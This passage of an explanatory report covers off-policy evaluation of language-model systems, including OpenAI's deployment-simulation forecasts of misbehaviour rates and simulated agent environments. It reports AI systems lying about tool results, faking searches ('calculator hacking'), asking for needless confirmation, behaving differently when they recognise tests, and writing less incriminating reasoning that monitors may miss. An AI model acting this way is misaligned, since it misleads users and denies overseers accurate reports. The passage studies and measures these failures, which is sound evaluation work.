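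The assumption is weakest where a small edit greatly changes the quality of a reply. A reply that recommends 50 mg of a drug will probably lie very close to one that recommends 5 mg, though a doctor would rate them very differently. If the judges' scores reflect the difference, their error may still be smooth. If not, the method can assign the dangerous reply the same small error as the safe one.

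The choice of embedding matters too. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the neural embedding with simple word statistics, the error for GPT-4 with voting judges rose from 0.029 to 0.114, only slightly better than weighting all the errors equally, though word statistics did well in other settings.

The weights also don't reveal a gap. They sum to 1 by construction, so a new kind of response still gets matched to the nearest rated responses, however far away they are. An evaluator could report these distances and have people rate the new responses that are furthest from any match. More old ratings help only slowly, because part of the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of ratings and d is the number of dimensions that the embeddings effectively fill. With ten dimensions, halving that part of the error takes about a thousand times as many ratings.

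### Choices among a few options

Many changes to a language-model system leave the text generator unchanged and alter only a choice from a short list, such as whether to search the web, which of several models answers a request, which system prompt applies or whether to refuse. The earlier methods apply in full to these changes.

The effective sample size can depend heavily on what counts as the action, as a change of system prompt shows. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the old policy never used the new prompt, so the weights had to be ratios of token probabilities, and the effective sample size was 0.6%. If the operator had assigned the new prompt to a random tenth of requests, the choice of prompt would have been the action. Each of those records would have had a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would have been 10% however long the answers were.

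Refusals work in a similar way. Suppose the old model refuses some type of request 20% of the time and the new one refuses 60%. The weights are 3 for refusals and 0.5 for answers, and the effective sample size is 50%. These weights account only for the change in how often the model refuses. If the new model also writes different answers, the logged ratings of the old answers don't apply to the new ones. The running example has the same limitation. If a language model carries out the automatic actions and the revision changes how it does so, the logged success rate of 0.8 on routine cases describes only the old version.

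Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied the standard estimators in this way. Their health coach used a fixed language model, and they evaluated only two decisions per turn. These were which tool to use, if any (web search, code or email), and whether to answer briefly or in detail, giving eight possible actions. The log contains 350 turns, 280 of them rated, from 23 sessions with seven students.

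The weights were far less extreme than weights for text are. Ozolcer and Bae capped them at 50, and the cap affected at most 0.29% of them, or about one turn. One of their candidate policies used a tool in every turn. To keep it within the support, they had it choose among the tools in the same proportions as the old policy.

However, the log is too small to settle much. The combined score weights user satisfaction and tool results differently depending on a user's health literacy. On that score, always using a tool had an estimated value of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. Never using a tool came out slightly ahead on each of the two unweighted parts, so the ranking depends on the weights.

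Averages also hid differences between users. Always using a tool appeared to help people with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities, and to harm people with low literacy and high confidence. But there were only seven students in four groups, so each estimate is based on about two people. This is weak evidence about who benefits from tools, though it is a good reason to report results by group, as Ozolcer and Bae recommend.

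Ozolcer and Bae also reconstructed the propensities from the log, and their model for the choice of tool was only moderately well calibrated.

When a policy routes requests between models, changes to the pool of models can leave it without support in the log. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a system that sends each request to one model from a pool, and the operator can add, remove or update models between evaluation periods. A newly added or updated model has no support in the old log. If an updated model keeps its name, an evaluator may overlook this and credit it with its predecessor's results. OrcaRouter avoids the problem at the start by learning from data that show how every model in the pool did on every request.

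Short lists of actions stop helping when many decisions depend on one another. Ozolcer and Bae treated each turn separately and don't claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) weighted whole sequences of treatment decisions, using the records of 500 patients. For a language model that chose the treatments, the effective sample size was 2.1 patients, and one patient had 63% of the total weight, even after the ratio at each step was capped. The cap affected 89% of the steps.

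For language-model agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses no weights. Its method learns a model of how the environment responds from logged runs, then simulates the new agent in that model. This is a form of the direct method and has the same weakness on actions that the old agents never took.

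## What does running the revised model on logged prompts add?

Importance weights fail on long text because the log holds the old model's responses and almost none that the new model would write. An operator who has the new model can collect those responses by running it on the logged prompts. The log still lacks the reactions of the people or systems that would have received them.

Whether the missing reactions matter depends on the outcome. A grader can usually tell from the text alone whether a response is abusive. In that case, let aᵢ′ be a fresh response from the candidate to logged prompt xᵢ, and let g be its grade. The estimate is a plain average:

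V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ g(xᵢ, aᵢ′), with aᵢ′ drawn from π(·|xᵢ).

Grading the revised model's responses to logged prompts requires no propensities or response weights, so a 500-token answer reduces precision no more than a one-word answer does. The grader can still be wrong, and its calibration needs checking for each new model.

Other outcomes occur only after the user receives the response, such as whether they act on the advice. The log has these outcomes only for the old responses, so the evaluator must again predict what would follow from responses that nobody received, and lack of support is as much of a problem as before.

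In the running example, replaying 1,000 logged cases confirms that the candidate would act on the 100 rare ones. If an expert can judge whether each decision is right by reading it, grading all 1,000 gives an estimate centred on the true value of 0.67, with a standard error of 0.015, the same as a live trial. But if success means that the customer doesn't appeal within a month, replay adds no information about outcomes in the rare cases.

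### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate write the next response.
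3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of flagged responses as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. Its 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate, and misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

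| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but acts as if it had carried out a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation did correctly predict that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate.

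Two of the three hypotheses Williams and colleagues registered were that the forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from the previous model, and that they would beat forecasts from OpenAI's usual test. That test uses prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the categories. They updated the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation.

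| Version | Beats previous rate | Beats usual test |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, before release | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April forecasts, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The data never supported the hypothesis about the previous rate. They favoured the simulation over the usual test, but Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they accept that the final result is not confirmatory.

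The simulation did better than the usual test where rates changed a lot. Across three releases, 13 harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the usual test predicted 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were ties on extremism, where it found no unsafe responses from either model. Without those three, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the usual test on 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage.

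For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate was also closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The result for the 11 categories overstates the simulation's advantage, because they were selected for changes that guarantee the previous rate is wrong by at least that factor. An evaluator also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

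In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and realised rates over 60 pairs of category and release. But some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects these differences will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

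The remaining hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 3 in 100,000, and the audit of real conversations found none. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### Two sources of forecast error

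To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / realised rate = (simulated rate on old prompts / simulated rate on new prompts) × (simulated rate on new prompts / realised rate).

The left-hand factor measures the effect of using prompts from GPT-5.2's users. The right-hand factor keeps the model and the source of the prompts the same, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one. If the old prompts double the rate and the simulated environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

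The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

Using prompts from the most recent weeks might reduce the remaining error. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain part of the weekly variation.

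Later system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, have used the method differently. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same source of conversations. If the simulated environment multiplies both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels in the ratio of the rates. The comparison predicted about the same amount of harmful content overall, with a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses) and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses on mental health. Only these two changes were statistically significant, and the test used a lenient threshold of 0.1 with no correction for testing many categories, so one of them could easily be chance.

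When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, which suggests that the simulation environment had improved. But OpenAI couldn't check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime. A forecast can be tested only if the developer keeps the measurement procedure fixed until the outcomes are in.

### Old prompts and new uses

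Replay removes the need for overlap between the two models' responses, but the old prompts still have to represent the new ones. Write p_old(x) and p_new(x) for the probability of a prompt before and after release, and f(x) for the candidate's failure rate on it. The failure rate after release is

E_new[f(x)] = E_old[ (p_new(x)/p_old(x)) · f(x) ].

This is importance weighting again, with weights on contexts instead of actions. It requires p_old(x) > 0 wherever p_new(x) > 0.

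Weighting works well if the shift in prompts is moderate and known. Suppose coding requests rise from 20% to 40% of prompts, and the candidate model fails on 5 in 100,000 of them but only 1 in 100,000 of the others. The plain average over old prompts is 1.8 failures per 100,000. Giving coding requests a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0.75 corrects this to 2.6, and the effective sample size is still 80% of the number of records. Weighting is difficult mainly because it requires knowing p_new, the new distribution of prompts, before release.

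New uses are a bigger problem, because the log contains no prompts from them to weight. Suppose a new tool attracts 2% of requests, and the candidate fails on 100 in 100,000 of these and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 per 100,000. Trimming the unfamiliar prompts gives a rate of 1 per 100,000 and misses about two-thirds of all failures. Replay omits these prompts even if no one chooses to trim them, because they are not in the old log.

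Worst-case bounds offer little help with rare failures. If the candidate could fail on every unfamiliar prompt, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2,001 per 100,000. The bound would guarantee a rate below 2 per 100,000 only if no more than about 1 in 100,000 prompts were unfamiliar.

The measured effect of changing prompts was modest for the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues warn that this is not evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. Their sample also excludes business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

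Even familiar conversations can give misleading results, because their earlier turns contain the old model's answers. With a new model, the conversation might have been different by the fifth turn. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

An operator can leave unfamiliar prompts to the old model, as in a limited release, but the old model is untested on them too. Writing or collecting prompts for the new use is often better, because running the candidate on them exposes no users to it. But models can often recognise artificial prompts as tests and may behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of conventional evaluations.

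Outside auditors rarely have access to recent logs. To see how well public data could replace them, Williams and colleagues ran three models on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection made in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An auditor could use WildChat to find large problems, but it is too imprecise to detect small differences between releases.

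### How many conversations does a rare failure require?

Suppose the candidate fails on average once in 100,000 responses. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), where p is the failure rate. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so an evaluator needs about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For the same reason, an evaluator who finds no failures in 300,000 responses can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

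Measuring the rate takes more, because the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np).

| Aim, for a true rate of 1 in 100,000 | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one failure, with 95% probability | 300,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 50%, with 95% confidence | 1.5 million |
| Estimate it to within 20%, with 95% confidence | 9.6 million |
| Detect a doubling between two models, with 80% power | 2.4 million per model |

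Finding an unknown kind of failure also takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten such kinds. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out rates above 2.9 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 2 million conversations.

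OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 37% of samples of 200,000 messages would contain no examples. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would be missing from about 90% of samples of a million conversations.

The grader's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, it produces about ten false flags for every real failure. The forecast and the realised rate would still agree, at about 11 per 100,000, because the same grader produced both. A successful forecast therefore shows that the simulation predicts what the grader will flag, and the evaluator has to check separately whether the flags are right.

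Sampling risky prompts more heavily can reduce the number of responses needed. Suppose 1% of prompts account for 90% of failures, and the evaluator can identify them in advance. Drawing half of the sample from these prompts gives them a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and all others a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The evaluator then needs only about a fifth as many responses for the same precision. Importance weighting is safe here because the evaluator chooses the sampling probabilities and can keep them all above zero. This method still can't find failures on prompts that are absent from the log.

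### When the outcome depends on users

If users choose between models, their ratings are biased in the same way as a recommender's log that doesn't record which kind of user saw each item. For example, readers who like short summaries may pick a model that writes them and then rate it highly.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources to deal with this: a large log in which users chose the model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and replay of the models on stored prompts. Let r*(x,a) be the mean outcome of response a to prompt x in the experiment. Their theorem gives the value of model j on prompt x as

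q(x,j) = E[ r*(x,a′) ], with a′ drawn from model j on prompt x.

Averaging q over prompts gives the model's overall value. The proof relies on random assignment, which makes a reader's hidden preferences unrelated to the model. If the response depends only on the prompt, the model and chance, those preferences are also unrelated to the response. The experiment's average outcome for a response therefore includes all kinds of readers in the right proportions, and replay measures how often each model would give that response.

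The log plays no part in this argument. It can make the estimates more precise afterwards, but it can't remove the bias.

The theorem has a support condition too. It covers only models that were in the experiment, and every response that replay can produce must have been possible in the experiment. The experiment's prompts must represent the prompts the models will receive after release, and people must react to a given response the same way after release as they did in the experiment. The theorem also covers only a single exchange, because in a longer conversation a user's hidden preferences shape the later prompts.

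Replay is of limited use before release. If a model was in the experiment, its average outcome there is already an unbiased estimate of its value, so replay mainly adds precision by using ratings of one model's responses to help estimate another's value. The same approach would work for a new model if the experiment's models could have given all of its responses. With free text, the evaluator would need a reward model to extend the ratings to new wordings, and would depend on that reward model wherever the new responses differ in substance from the rated ones.

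Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating r*. One benchmark had 48 news articles and 20 summarising systems. The table gives the average regret, which is how far the chosen system's score falls short of the best score available for each article.

| Logged outcomes | Randomised outcomes | Log and experiment pooled | Log only | Experiment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 |
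| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0120 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0120 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 |

Adding the log to the experiment helped when there were only 20 randomised outcomes, but made the results slightly worse when there were 200. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the score so that only near-perfect summaries did well, the experiment alone was better on average than the pooled data (0.0376 against 0.0423, where lower is better). No method was best in every setting, and in a second benchmark on software bugs, the ranking of methods depended on how much the score rewarded an actual fix.

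These results provide little evidence about how well the design corrects for confounding. The log alone did almost as well as the pooled data, so the confounding in this benchmark seems to have done little harm. Jin and Syrgkanis also built both the log and the experiment by resampling one stored summary per article and system, and they acknowledge that this doesn't test the theorem directly. They recommend confirming any release decision with a live randomised trial.

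### Agents in simulated environments

For an agent, the missing reactions come from tools and websites as well as people. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so the evaluator can't replay a whole task from stored prompts. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the evaluation is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues use a second language model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The imitator had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. A detector based on GPT-5.4 was used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. It classified the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close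 to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is strong evidence of realism, at least against this detector. However, as Williams and colleagues point out, the original run is less useful when the new agent takes a different path. Lack of support therefore becomes a problem again as a task goes on, especially for the agents that differ most from the old one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is useful for comparing the two models, but a sample of that size can't rule out failures rarer than about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitors relied on that reasoning, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour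 they missed.

A learned world model, like the one in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, replaces the whole environment. After each of the agent's actions, the model generates the next observation in a compressed numerical form, and another component predicts the reward. The policy's estimated value is the average total reward over many simulated runs.

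The test used four environments, including an online shop and a set of household tasks. Importance weighting worked poorly because a single run's weight could reach 10¹⁵. Over six comparisons, the world model's rankings of agents had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with their real performance, compared with 0.48 for self-normalised importance sampling and −0.61 for plain importance sampling.

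But five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, with each version acting randomly 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. If more randomness reliably makes an agent worse, sorting the versions by randomness would do at least as well as the world model. The remaining comparison, with ten versions of two trained agents, is more informative. Its correlation was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

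The method also steers each generated observation towards futures in which the agent's own actions are likely. This improved the rankings in a test with one random seed, but it is hard to justify as a model of the environment, because a shop returns the same page for the same click, whichever agent clicked. The steering could therefore bias the estimated values even if the ranking is right. The paper measures only rankings and does not test agents whose actions never appear in the old runs. It suggests using the world model to shortlist agents, then using a small number of live runs to test those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.
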